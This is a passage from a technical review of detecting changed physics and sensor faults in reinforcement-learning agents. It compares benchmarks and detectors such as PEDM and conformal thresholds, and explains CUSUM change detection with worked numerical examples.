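Haider and colleagues would call this change semantic but minor. They don't expect an alarm, and they consider a missed detection acceptable in most circumstances because the policy performs as well as before. That seems sensible for the lander, but it makes the size of a change depend on the policy's reward, and a better policy can handle a larger change. In their own experiments, the disturbances they chose as severe cut the reward on CartPole by only 2%, because the policy corrected for them. They also acknowledge that a process could change drastically without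 affecting the reward, and they leave such cases out. It is therefore unclear how their scheme would classify a lander that still scores 230 points in much stronger gravity.

The 1% change is a semantic anomaly as Nasvytis and colleagues define it, because it alters the transition function and they set no minimum size. Their definition has the advantage of not depending on the policy, but no detector could satisfy it, since even a change in the tenth decimal place of gravity would count.

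For Müller and colleagues, the answer depends on what the designers declared normal. If training covered gravity from 5% below to 5% above the standard value, the context is familiar. If training used a single value, the new one is unfamiliar unless somebody has ruled that small differences in gravity are irrelevant. Müller and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to decide what counts as a "small change". Developers of self-driving cars already do something similar when they specify the conditions, such as types of weather, in which a car must operate safely. This looks like the most practical of the three answers, since it ties novelty to a written specification that a tester can check, but it doesn't help much with changes that nobody thought of when writing it.

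Müller and colleagues also see a tension between detecting anomalies and making agents robust. Training for robustness often teaches an agent to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, but the task as specified may omit something important. A car whose only goal is to drive between two places on a motorway might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road. Müller and colleagues want agents that keep acting sensibly in new conditions and still report them. They leave open whether methods that improve robustness make detection worse.

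None of the three accounts clearly covers the lander that starts at a tilt of 70 degrees, even though the policy never encountered this state in training. The transition function is unchanged, so Haider and colleagues would not call it OOD. The sensors are accurate, so it isn't a sensory anomaly either, unless accurate readings of unfamiliar states count as a change in the observations. The context is arguably unchanged too. The broader definition by Mittag and colleagues does cover it, because it includes a departure from training in any part of the loop.

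### Altered physics and corrupted frames

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark changes one setting in each altered environment. On CartPole, they vary gravity, the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and the force of each push. Each setting takes 18 abnormal values, from a tenth to ten times the standard one, giving 90 environments. Pendulum adds 40, with values from a twentieth to twenty times the standard. For the video game Pong, where the agent sees images, they corrupt the frames with Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur or coarse pixels, each at five levels of severity.

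The altered CartPole and Pendulum environments use no values between half and double the standard one, so the benchmark can't be used to test how a detector responds to slightly stronger gravity. It also excludes harmless changes, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the trained policy in all the altered environments, then tested the detectors only in those where it failed. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent failures, but it means detectors aren't penalized for needless alarms over harmless changes. The type of fault also depends on the task. Pong has corrupted images and normal rules, while CartPole and Pendulum have altered physics and accurate readings.

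Müller and colleagues are sceptical of image corruption as a test for agents. They describe one experiment that replaced some of an agent's observations with ones from a different environment, and another that turned the images upside down. An ordinary image model could probably detect both changes without information about actions or their consequences. In their view, such tests use reinforcement learning only as a source of images. They call for subtler anomalies that belong to the environment and that developers could not have anticipated, such as occasional road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs. They accept that tests with such anomalies will be less general, because a meaningful anomaly on a road has no counterpart in a warehouse.

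### Faults that begin partway through an episode

Danesh and Fern made their benchmark more realistic by letting the agent start normally. The seven environments are CartPole, Acrobot, the lander and four simulated walking or hopping robots. Each environment comes with 10,000 normal trajectories, and each fault comes with 1,000 trajectories in which it begins at a random time. They avoided faults that make the agent fall or crash soon after onset, because a crash is trivial to detect and the aim is to raise the alarm before it happens. They therefore corrupted at most 20% of the sensor readings, or one of the lander's eight.

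The word "dynamics" in the paper's title has caused some confusion. Danesh and Fern mean the dynamics of a "temporal process", and if that process is the stream of observations, both a broken sensor and stronger gravity change it. Haider and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both criticise the benchmark for consisting only of corrupted observations. They presumably worked from an earlier version, because four of its eight faults do alter the environment's response: wind from the left, wind from the right, changed gravity, and changed components such as engine power or pole length. In all seven environments, Danesh and Fern's detectors had a lower average AUROC on these four faults than on the sensor faults, so a benchmark made only of sensor faults would have overstated how well the detectors work.

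The gravity settings are close to the mild change discussed above. Normal gravity is 9.8, and the faulty values lie between 9 and 11 for CartPole and between 9 and 10 for the lander. Both ranges include the normal value, so some trajectories labelled anomalous may be almost indistinguishable from normal ones. Yet the lander's average reward fell from 213.5 to 100.5, a surprisingly large effect for a change of at most about 8%. If the figure is right, a mild change in gravity isn't always harmless.

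These numbers warrant some caution. When Haider and colleagues ran the sensor faults themselves, they could not reproduce the original detection results, and the faults affected the policies differently. Both Danesh and Fern's lander and Haider and colleagues' lander normally scored a little over 200 points, but with Gaussian noise the first averaged 185.8 and the second −129.4. Faults with the same name can evidently differ in severity, so AUROCs from different papers may not be comparable even when the benchmark is nominally the same.

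### Minor and severe disturbances

Haider and colleagues built a benchmark for changes in the transition function, a problem they consider neglected. They used four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: CartPole, the half-cheetah, Reacher (a robot arm reaches for a target) and Pusher (an arm pushes an object). Besides the three action faults, they multiply the mass of every body part by a constant, or apply a constant external force to one part, such as the arm's forearm. Minor versions change a value by 1%, and severe versions change it by up to 100%. They adjusted the severe changes for each task so that the policy would perform visibly worse without failing completely. The faults start at random times, and each result covers 100 episodes.

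As Haider and colleagues expected, no detector could reliably find the minor disturbances. But most of the simpler detectors did much worse than guessing, with AUROCs on CartPole mostly between 0.23 and 0.35. They trace this to the start of each episode, when the system moves quickly to a stable position and then stays there. This movement is brief, so its states are rare in the training data, and detectors that look for rare states give them high scores. The movement usually comes before the fault, though, so the benchmark labels it normal.

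An invented episode shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose it has 200 steps, the movement takes the first 20, and a fault begins after step 60. A detector that can't see the fault at all gives the first 20 steps a high score and every other step the same low one. A random faulty step then loses to a normal step from the opening movement, which accounts for 20 of the 60 normal steps, and ties with the other 40. Counting a tie as half a win, as is usual, gives

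$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{20}{60}\times 0 + \frac{40}{60}\times 0.5 \approx 0.33$$

A blind detector "should" get 0.5, and in a matched-time comparison it would.

This affects how we should read the AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 that Nasvytis and colleagues later reported for their own detector on the minor disturbances, reusing those from CartPole and Reacher. These scores may not mean that changes of 1% are detectable, because they report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, so a score of 0.25 appears as 0.75. In nine of the ten cases, their detector also scored lower on the severe version of a disturbance than on the minor one. They attribute its weakness on severe faults to the ten-step window it needs to compute its features. That could explain a delay, but not why a larger fault should be harder to find than a smaller one. An inverted score caused by the opening movement would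 produce this pattern, though the published figures don't prove that it did.

The benchmark leaves out changes to the goal, the starting states and other agents. It also has little between 1% and the severe setting, except for a series of tests on Reacher with forces of increasing strength. In those tests, detection improved as the force grew and the reward fell.

### New keys and harmless lava

Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board, make it easy to change rules instead of physical constants. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) builds on MiniGrid, an existing collection of boards with keys, locked doors and lava, and provides eleven example changes. Some alter objects, so that a door opens with a blue key instead of a yellow one, needs two keys, or no longer has a lock. Others alter the agent's actions, so that it may have to repeat a command before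 anything happens, or may move faster when it carries nothing.

Balloch and colleagues also classify changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the shortest successful route longer, as when a door needs a second key. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a locked door stands open. A "delta" change leaves the length the same, as when one key replaces another. Shortcuts differ from the harmful changes that the other benchmarks concentrate on. An agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching a key for the open door and earn exactly the same reward as before. By the standard of Haider and colleagues, this change doesn't warrant an alarm, although the agent is now wasting effort.

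Such a change can stay hidden, like the lander's dead engine. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which also uses NovGrid, notes that the agent can't observe these novelties directly and has to experience them. If lava becomes safe to walk on, a well-trained agent will never find out, because it has learned to avoid lava.

NovGrid suits research on adaptation better than research on detection. The change takes effect at the start of an episode that the experimenter chooses, while the agent is still learning, and the built-in metrics measure how well the agent adapts. Because the change never begins partway through an episode, there is no onset within an episode from which to measure detection delay. Müller and colleagues insist that safety-critical settings require detection within steps, not episodes. NovGrid also keeps the task,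 action set and observation format fixed. Balloch and colleagues excluded new rewards because they consider such changes closer to research on agents that learn a series of tasks.

Balloch and colleagues describe three other game-like benchmarks that add some of the missing variety. NovelGridworlds, by Goel and colleagues, is a Minecraft-inspired grid for studying changes in how objects interact when the agent uses them. Science Birds includes changes in observations as well as in the game world. GNOME, a version of Monopoly, involves long-term strategy and several players, so it includes the other agents that the physics benchmarks lack.

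## Can a learned model of the environment reveal that its dynamics have changed?

When the lander's engine produces too much thrust, the craft reaches a speed of 0.42 instead of the expected 0.46. To detect that gap without knowing the equations of motion, a detector needs a learned dynamics model. The developer runs the trained policy in normal conditions, records every state, action and next state, and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. After deployment, the model predicts the next state at each step, and the anomaly score measures how far the actual next state is from the prediction.

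Learned dynamics models are accurate only over short horizons, which is a serious problem for planning. Haider and colleagues point out that a detector can avoid this problem by checking one transition at a time, starting from the observed state at every step. The harder problem is deciding how large a gap between the predicted and observed states should signal a change, since even a lander working normally in gusty weather will rarely match an average prediction exactly.

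### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

Haider and colleagues designed their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), for this problem. They recorded 50 normal episodes per task, trained the model on 45, and used the other five to set the threshold.

Each network takes the state $s$ and action $a$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every reading in the next state, which together define a Gaussian distribution. For one reading with observed value $s'$, training minimises

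$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(s,a)}{2} + \frac{\left(s' - \mu(s,a)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2(s,a)}$$

The second term penalises errors in the predicted mean, but less when the predicted variance is large. The first term penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss by predicting a large variance for every transition. The sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so the network learns to predict larger variances for noisier transitions.

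PEDM uses an ensemble of five such networks. As in the ensemble by Chua and colleagues, each one trains on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. At each step after deployment, the detector draws 200 samples from each network's Gaussian. These 1,000 samples are possible next states. The detector compares each of them with the state that the agent actually reached, averages the squared differences over the $d$ readings, and uses the smallest result as the anomaly score:

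$$h = \min_{b,\,k}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat{s}_i^{\,(b,k)} - s'_i\right)^2$$

Here $b$ is the network and $k$ the sample.

An example shows why the minimum error is used rather than the average. Suppose the lander is falling at 0.50 and fires its main engine, and gusts normally scatter the next speed around 0.46. The table uses five invented samples instead of 1,000 to keep the arithmetic short. It gives their squared errors, in millionths, when the next speed is 0.445, which is normal for a gusty day, and when it is 0.42, which results from the faulty engine.

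| Sampled speed | Error if the outcome is 0.445 (gust) | Error if the outcome is 0.42 (fault) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.443 | 4 | 529 |
| 0.455 | 100 | 1,225 |
| 0.461 | 256 | 1,681 |
| 0.468 | 529 | 2,304 |
| 0.472 | 729 | 2,704 |
| Average | 324 | 1,689 |
| Minimum | 4 | 529 |

The average error is about five times higher for the fault than for the gust, but the minimum error is about 130 times higher. Samples of other possible outcomes raise the average even when the actual outcome is normal, while the minimum stays low if just one sample is close to what happened. In experiments by Haider and colleagues, the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum.

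The minimum can also miss faults, because with enough samples, one will be close to almost any outcome, including a faulty one. Haider and colleagues did not have this problem with 200 samples per network, probably because a sample has to be close in every reading, and their tasks have between 5 and 23 readings. But if the gusts scattered the speed by 0.04 rather than 0.01, the faulty outcome would be well within the normal range, and no score based on speed alone could distinguish it from a normal outcome.

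Haider and colleagues tried setting the threshold at the mean score on the five held-out episodes, at the maximum, and at 1.5 times the maximum. They compared these by F1, which is high only if most alarms are correct and most anomalous steps trigger one. The maximum was best on three tasks, with F1 between 0.75 and 0.92. On the half-cheetah, it reached only 0.60, against 0.83 for the mean. They attribute this to the half-cheetah's longer episodes, which last 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200. The held-out data therefore contain more chance peaks, and the highest peak sets the threshold. A drawback of using the maximum is that collecting more clean data makes the detector less sensitive.

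### How well does it detect altered physics?

The table gives the AUROCs that Haider and colleagues measured for their minor and severe disturbances. For severe disturbances, it also gives the best AUROC among the eight other detectors they tested on each task.

| Task | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | Best other detector, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
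| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

PEDM performs close to chance on the minor disturbances, while most other detectors perform worse than chance. Its prediction error rises only slightly during the opening movement that inverted their scores.

CartPole is the strongest case for the approach. The policy there corrects for severe disturbances so well that the cart and pole stay in familiar positions, and a detector that uses only states detects little change. But the policy has to push differently to do this, and each push has an unexpected effect, so the model's prediction error rises.

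On the other tasks, the advantage over simpler methods is smaller. The best alternative was usually a nearest-neighbour search over recorded transitions, which scores a new combination of state, action and next state by its distance to the closest ones in the training data. This is almost a dynamics model without a neural network, and it did as well as PEDM on the half-cheetah. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *DEEDEE* that two simple statistics of a trajectory match or beat contemporary detectors.

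Later tests by other groups confirm that PEDM can detect altered physics, but its performance depends heavily on how much the physics changes. Mittag and colleagues tested it on the lander, multiplying every change in the state by a constant after onset. In matched-time comparisons, its AUROC was 0.61 for a factor of 1.15, 0.83 for 1.6 and 0.93 for 2.2. The false-positive rate at 95% recall fell from 70% to 17% over the same range.

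Even at a factor of 2.2, the alarm took an average of 297 of the 334 remaining steps to go off. Few scores under the fault exceeded the threshold, which Mittag and colleagues had set at the highest clean score. Engineers using PEDM should probably choose a lower threshold and accept some false alarms.

The overpowered main engine should suit PEDM perfectly, because the fault consists entirely in the wrong response to a particular action. Yet PEDM's AUROC was only 0.64. Part of the reason may be how the benchmark labels the data. Every step after onset counts as anomalous, but the fault alters only those on which the policy calls for the main engine. If these made up 27% of the steps, a detector that was perfect on them and guessed on the rest would get

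$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 0.64$$

The 27% is chosen to match the result, so this shows only that the AUROC can be low even when detection on the affected steps is good. An alarm rule that keeps track of occasional high scores might do much better than expected from the AUROC.

### Prediction error or disagreement?

The disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a second possible score. Its advantage is that it can be computed before the agent acts, whereas prediction error can be computed only after the action has had its effect.

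Haider and colleagues tested a score close to disagreement, the variance of all 1,000 samples. On severe disturbances, its AUROC was 0.49 on CartPole, 0.70 on the half-cheetah, 0.74 on Pusher and 0.48 on Reacher, lower than that of the prediction error on every task. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes on anomalous states, which keeps the variance low when it should rise.

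Some of the failures probably occur because the networks receive a familiar state and action and all predict the normal outcome, as with the overpowered engine. Training more varied networks would not help in these cases, although it might help in unfamiliar states where the networks make the same mistake.

The comparison puts disagreement at a slight disadvantage, because the variance of all samples also includes the noise that each network predicts, so a familiar but gusty state would score high. The disagreement detector that Mittag and colleagues tested uses only the spread between the networks' predictions, but it still did worse than PEDM, with an average matched-time AUROC of 0.720 against 0.874 over the nine lander faults. It raised alarms sooner, after 132 steps on average instead of 272, but the two detectors set their thresholds by different rules, so the delays are weak evidence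 about the scores themselves.

Haider and colleagues also tried scoring each outcome by the probability density that the predicted Gaussians assign to it. This score did almost as well as sampling on CartPole, which has five readings, but on the half-cheetah, which has 23, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for sampling. With many readings, the density is a product of many factors, so tiny errors in the prediction can make a normal outcome look extremely improbable.

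### Predicting several steps ahead

Danesh and Fern had already used prediction errors in 2021, with a recurrent implicit quantile network. A recurrent network has a memory that it updates with each observation. This one predicts from past observations, not from the agent's actions, so it has to learn the agent's policy as well as the environment's dynamics.

The quantile part replaces the Gaussian. The network receives the observations and a level between 0 and 1. Given a level of 0.9, for example, it learns to output the value that the next reading stays below 90% of the time. At that level, the training loss penalizes a guess that is too low about nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best guess is a high one. Random levels then produce random samples of the next reading, and the distribution can have any shape.

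To forecast further ahead, the detector feeds each sample back in as if it were the next observation and repeats this up to the chosen horizon. Errors can build up, so Danesh and Fern trained the networks partly on their own predictions. Five models with eight samples each yield 40 forecasts for every step. The anomaly score is the average absolute distance between these forecasts and the actual observation.

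A longer prediction horizon should help with slow faults. Suppose the error of the tilt sensor grows by 0.01 degrees per step. After 200 steps, the reading is off by 2 degrees, but a one-step prediction starts from a reading that already contains nearly all of this error, so it differs from the new reading by only 0.01 degrees. A prediction made 20 steps earlier would differ by 0.2 degrees. Danesh and Fern compared horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps, and the longer ones considerably improved detection of growing sensor noise. For most other sensor faults, a single step was best, and longer horizons also delayed detection by roughly the length of the horizon.

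The memory and the ensemble both improved detection. On Acrobot, at a horizon of one step, the average AUROC over all faults was 0.89 with both. It fell to 0.78 when a fixed window of recent observations replaced the memory, and to 0.82 when a single model replaced the ensemble of five.

The method's weak point was false alarms. Danesh and Fern converted the scores into alarms with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence. In the lander tests with altered dynamics, it raised alarms on 8% of normal steps and took an average of 6.7 steps to detect the change. That delay is less impressive than it looks, because alarms raised independently at random on 8% of steps would detect the change in only about 12 steps on average. Danesh and Fern consider false-alarm rates of around 10% too high for practical use and say that they need to fall by orders of magnitude.

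The method did worse in later tests. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results and measured AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.67 on their severe disturbances. They think access to the actions explains much of PEDM's advantage, but their other experiments only partly support this. Adding actions to an ordinary recurrent predictor raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 on CartPole and from 0.59 to 0.68 on Pusher, but by at most 0.02 on the other two tasks.

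### What does a conformal threshold guarantee?

PEDM's threshold has no guaranteed error rate. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) try to provide one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*.

Their detector uses a conditional variational autoencoder to reconstruct the next state rather than predict it. The encoder compresses the next state into a random code with a Gaussian distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the state from this code. Both networks also receive the previous state, so they learn which next states normally follow it. The action is not a separate input because the policy is fixed. The reconstruction error should be small for transitions that were common in training and large for rare ones. However, unlike a prediction model, the autoencoder receives the next state as input, and as Mittag and colleagues note, a powerful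 autoencoder may reconstruct abnormal inputs too well.

The threshold comes from inductive conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from normal data. Suppose there are 1,000 reconstruction errors from normal transitions, and the new transition is normal too. Suppose also that all 1,001 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of taking any rank, so the probability that it exceeds the 950th smallest calibration error is

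$$\frac{51}{1001} \approx 0.05$$

This limit on false alarms holds however good the autoencoder is. It does not show how often the detector will catch a changed environment, because no data from a changed environment went into the limit.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim to guarantee the true-positive rate, the share of anomalous transitions that the detector catches. They sort the calibration errors from smallest to largest, choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and set the threshold to the error at that fraction of the list. They claim that the true-positive rate is then at least $1-\delta$. For a guaranteed rate of 95%, $\delta$ has to be 0.05, so with 1,000 normal errors the threshold is the 50th smallest. But about 95% of normal errors exceed that threshold too. The guarantee assumes that anomalous errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, an assumption that has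 to be tested before the detector can be relied on.

They acknowledge that a high guaranteed rate brings many false positives, so they use five autoencoders and raise an alarm only if all five errors exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, a normal transition would still trigger an alarm with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. The rule can also reduce the share of detected anomalies to below 95%, so the claimed guarantee doesn't follow even if anomalous errors tend to be larger.

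With a high threshold, such as the 950th smallest error, the method has a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less per normal transition. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold can only lower that rate. But this depends on exchangeability, and Prashant and colleagues give no argument for it. Exchangeability is more plausible for whole episodes than for an agent's correlated transitions, which is another reason to calibrate per episode.

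The detector's measured performance does not depend on the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17%, measured on the lander with randomly chosen gravity, wind or turbulence, or with random changes to the actions. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.762 and PEDM reached 0.648, so the 17% is a relative improvement and the absolute difference is 0.11. The time-series detector by Nasvytis and colleagues reached 0.657, so the gain over the best competitor was about 16%.

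On the other three tasks, the AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.81, which is 0.02 to 0.06 higher than PEDM's. For random changes to the actions alone, the time-series detector was better on all three. The results overall suggest a modest improvement over PEDM, with a larger gain on the lander. PEDM's AUROC on CartPole was 0.69 here, far below the 0.96 in the table above, but the altered settings included many values close to normal and the two groups used different policies.

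### Surprise inside a world model

Some agents already contain a dynamics model. DreamerV2, which learns from images, first trains a world model to predict future observations, then trains its policy on runs simulated by that model. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) reuses the trained world model to detect novelty.

DreamerV2 has a memory $h$ of what has happened so far and compresses each new image $x$ into a short code $z$. It computes two probability distributions for that code, one from the memory alone and one from the memory and the image. The more these distributions differ, the less the image matched the model's prediction. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$, which is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows when $q$ gives little probability to values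 that are likely under $p$.

A simple detector would raise an alarm when this surprise exceeds a fixed threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning the threshold requires some idea of the anomalies to come. They instead compute a new limit at every step. Let $p$ be the distribution computed from memory and image, and let $h_0$ be an empty memory. A transition counts as normal as long as

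$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,p(z \mid h)] + \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,p(z \mid h_0, x)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,p(z \mid h_0)]$$

The first term measures the effect of losing the image, the second the effect of losing the memory, and the right-hand side the effect of losing both. In familiar conditions, memory and image largely agree, so either can make up for the loss of the other, and only losing both has a large effect. With invented numbers, the three values might be 2, 8 and 30. The first two add up to 10, which is less than 30, so the detector raises no alarm. If a door then vanishes from the game, the image no longer matches what the memory predicts. The values might become 25, 12 and 30, and because 37 exceeds 30, the detector raises an alarm.

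This inequality usually holds for a well-trained model, but it can fail on normal data. Early in training, for instance, it fails for nearly every observation. It also has no setting for the false-alarm rate, so an engineer can't use it to guarantee at most one false alarm in 50,000 steps.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector on small grid boards, Atari games and simulated robots seen through a camera, and measured false-positive rates of at most 1% in every unaltered environment. This is good for a detector without tuning, though even 1% per step produces many false alarms over a whole episode. Danesh and Fern's network, with settings tuned for each environment, had average false-positive rates of 28% on the robots and 31% on Atari. It had to process images in both cases, whereas its original tests used inputs of at most 28 readings.

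Detection was nearly perfect for many visible changes. When the cars in the game Freeway turned invisible, the AUROC was at least 0.99 and the alarm came almost immediately. Changes in physics were harder to detect. On a simulated pole-balancing robot, changes in damping gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78. On a four-legged robot, they gave 0.51, no better than guessing, with delays of 90 and 113 steps. The other two detectors in the comparison also failed on the four-legged robot, so the effect of damping on the images may have been too small to detect.

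How well the method works also depends on the type of world model. With a transformer-based one, the AUROCs for three changes to Freeway fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.68 and 0.88. Some diffusion models generate images directly and have no compressed code to compare, so the inequality doesn't apply to them.

### Normal transitions that are hard to predict

A high prediction error may only mean that the model is inaccurate in some part of its normal range, for example because transitions there are random. Chobanov's master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), criticises how both PEDM and Danesh and Fern's detector handle transitions with several possible outcomes.

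Suppose the lander touches down on a ridge and tips left or right with equal probability, so that its rotation speed becomes −1 or +1. A Gaussian fitted to these outcomes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PEDM's 1,000 samples will include some near −1 and some near +1, so neither outcome causes a false alarm. But even more samples will be near 0, so PEDM's score will also be close to zero if the craft balances on the ridge, which never happened in training.

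Danesh and Fern's network can learn that only −1 and +1 occur, but averaging the distances discards this information. If half the samples are −1 and half are +1, the average distance is 1 whether the outcome is −1, 0 or +1. If the craft normally tips to the right only one time in ten, this rare but normal outcome scores 1.8, while the common one scores 0.2. At least in this example, combining their flexible distribution with PEDM's minimum would give the right answer in every case.

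Researchers also disagree about whether inherently random transitions should trigger an alarm. Prashant and colleagues count a state as OOD if its outcome is highly random, even after plenty of training, because the policy can't rely on its actions there. This may usefully warn of risk, but it would raise alarms when conditions haven't changed.

Gaps in the training data can also cause false alarms. As a policy improves, it keeps to a few good routes, so a model trained alongside it gets little data from anywhere else. In one experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the agent had always crossed a grid board from left to right and had almost never seen the far side of a door. They then disabled the goal and counted only interactions with it as novel. The detector's accuracy was 0.49, partly because it raised alarms at ordinary views that the agent had never seen in training. After training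 that started from both sides of the board, accuracy rose to 0.91. Varied data from the unchanged environment are therefore worth collecting, even if the trained policy would never produce them.

### Changes that leave the prediction right

Prediction error can also miss a real change if the model predicts the new dynamics correctly. A model with memory may adapt to new physics without retraining. For example, suppose the training episodes covered a range of gravity values and the model learned to estimate gravity from the last few steps. If gravity then rises slightly beyond that range, the model's predictions may be wrong for a few steps, until it updates its estimate and the error returns to normal.

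Chobanov faces a version of this problem in his detector, which hides parts of a short trajectory and uses a network to fill them in. Leaving some states visible reduces false alarms because the network can use them to infer which of several possible outcomes occurred. But with more states visible, the network may also get better at reconstructing trajectories with changed dynamics. He therefore has to leave enough states visible to limit false alarms, but few enough that the detector can still pick up the change.

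Correlated noise can even lower the prediction error. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that anomalies which persist over time may have only a minor effect on individual transitions. In their test environments, the noise $Y_t$ on each reading is independent at first, $Y_t = \varepsilon_t$, and after onset it may follow

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

with a coefficient such as $\phi = 0.95$. Consider a model that predicts each reading by adding the expected change to the previous reading. Its error is the difference between two successive noise values. Before onset, this has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$. After onset, the noise itself is far larger, with a variance of about $10.3\sigma^2$, but successive values are so similar that the variance of their difference is only

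$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\phi} \approx 1.03\,\sigma^2$$

The readings are now much less accurate, but the average squared prediction error has halved. An alarm that triggers on high errors would be less likely to go off than before the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues report that the existing detectors they tested, including PEDM, could not identify such anomalies.

Finally, a good model may still predict correctly when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state under unchanged physics, as with the lander at a tilt of 70 degrees. In practice, a network's predictions often get worse outside its training data, so the error may rise anyway, but this depends on the model being imperfect. Disagreement among the networks should be better at detecting such cases, since it depends on how much data they had.

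Prashant and colleagues designed their detector to detect unfamiliar states as well. In unaltered environments, it distinguished rare states, such as those with very high speeds, from frequently visited ones with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94. A detector based on the uncertainty of the agent's value estimates did nearly as well, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. The researchers left PEDM out of this test because it was not designed for this purpose, so it is unclear whether reconstruction works better than ordinary prediction error here.

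## How should evidence be accumulated over an episode?

A detector that adds up evidence over time can find lasting faults too small to detect from any single score, as long as it doesn't mistake accumulated chance fluctuations for a fault. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and try to minimize the delay between a fault's onset and the alarm while keeping false alarms below a chosen limit.

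### From likelihood ratios to a running total

Suppose for now that we know both the normal transition dynamics, $P_0$, and the dynamics after the fault, $P_1$. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the dynamics produce the next state. The starting state and the policy don't depend on the fault, so their factors cancel when we divide the probability under $P_1$ by the probability under $P_0$. After $n$ transitions, the logarithm of the ratio is

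$$\lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} L_t, \qquad L_t = \ln\frac{P_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

In the two-state chain, a fault cuts the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.1, so each switch adds $\ln 9$ (about 2.2 nats) to the evidence for a fault, and each stay subtracts the same amount.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, adds up the log-likelihood ratios of successive observations until the sum leaves a fixed interval. It declares a fault if the sum leaves at the top and normal operation if it leaves at the bottom. Suppose the interval runs from $-\ln 1000$ to $\ln 1000$, or about −6.9 to 6.9. Any record that reaches the top is then at least 1,000 times as likely under the fault as under normal operation. The total probability of such records under the fault is at most 1, so the probability of a false alarm under normal operation is at most 1/1,000.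 Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that for independent, identically distributed observations, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory that grew from this test.

Wald's test suits data that are either all normal or all faulty, whereas an engine can fail in mid-flight. If we simply kept adding, the sum for the two-state chain would be about −176 after 100 normal steps, and a fault would need another 100 steps just to cancel that. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

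$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

This total equals the largest sum of evidence from any possible onset up to now (or zero, if every such sum is negative), so the detector doesn't need to be given the fault's start time. Suppose the total is zero when the fault starts, and the chain then switches twice, stays once and switches three more times. The total goes 2.2, 4.4, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8, and first passes an alarm height of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ at the sixth step.

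The same height limits false alarms. Each return to zero in effect starts a new test, which on normal data reaches the alarm height with probability at most 1/1,000. A false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 tests on average, and so at least 1,000 steps.

### How long does detection take?

After onset, the total grows on average by the expected value of $L_t$ under the changed dynamics, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the new and old transition probabilities. The delay is therefore roughly the alarm height $h$ divided by $D$. For the change from 0.9 to 0.1, $D$ is 1.76 nats per step and the delay is

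$$\frac{\ln 1000}{1.76} \approx 4 \text{ steps}$$

If the probability of staying falls only to 0.8, a switch adds $\ln 2$ and a stay subtracts 0.118, which gives

$$D = 0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.044 \text{ nats}$$

and a delay of about 155 steps. A fall to 0.85 would take about 565 steps, longer than a whole 500-step episode. If a fault persists between episodes, it makes sense to carry the total over instead of starting again from zero.

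If the mean time between false alarms were exactly 1,000 steps, about four in ten 500-step episodes would still contain one. The stricter limit calculated earlier, one false alarm in 50,000 steps, requires a height of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. This lengthens the two delays only to about 6 and 244 steps, because the height grows with the logarithm of the limit. A threshold on single transitions of this chain cannot meet such a limit, because the only suspicious event is a switch and normal operation produces one every ten steps.

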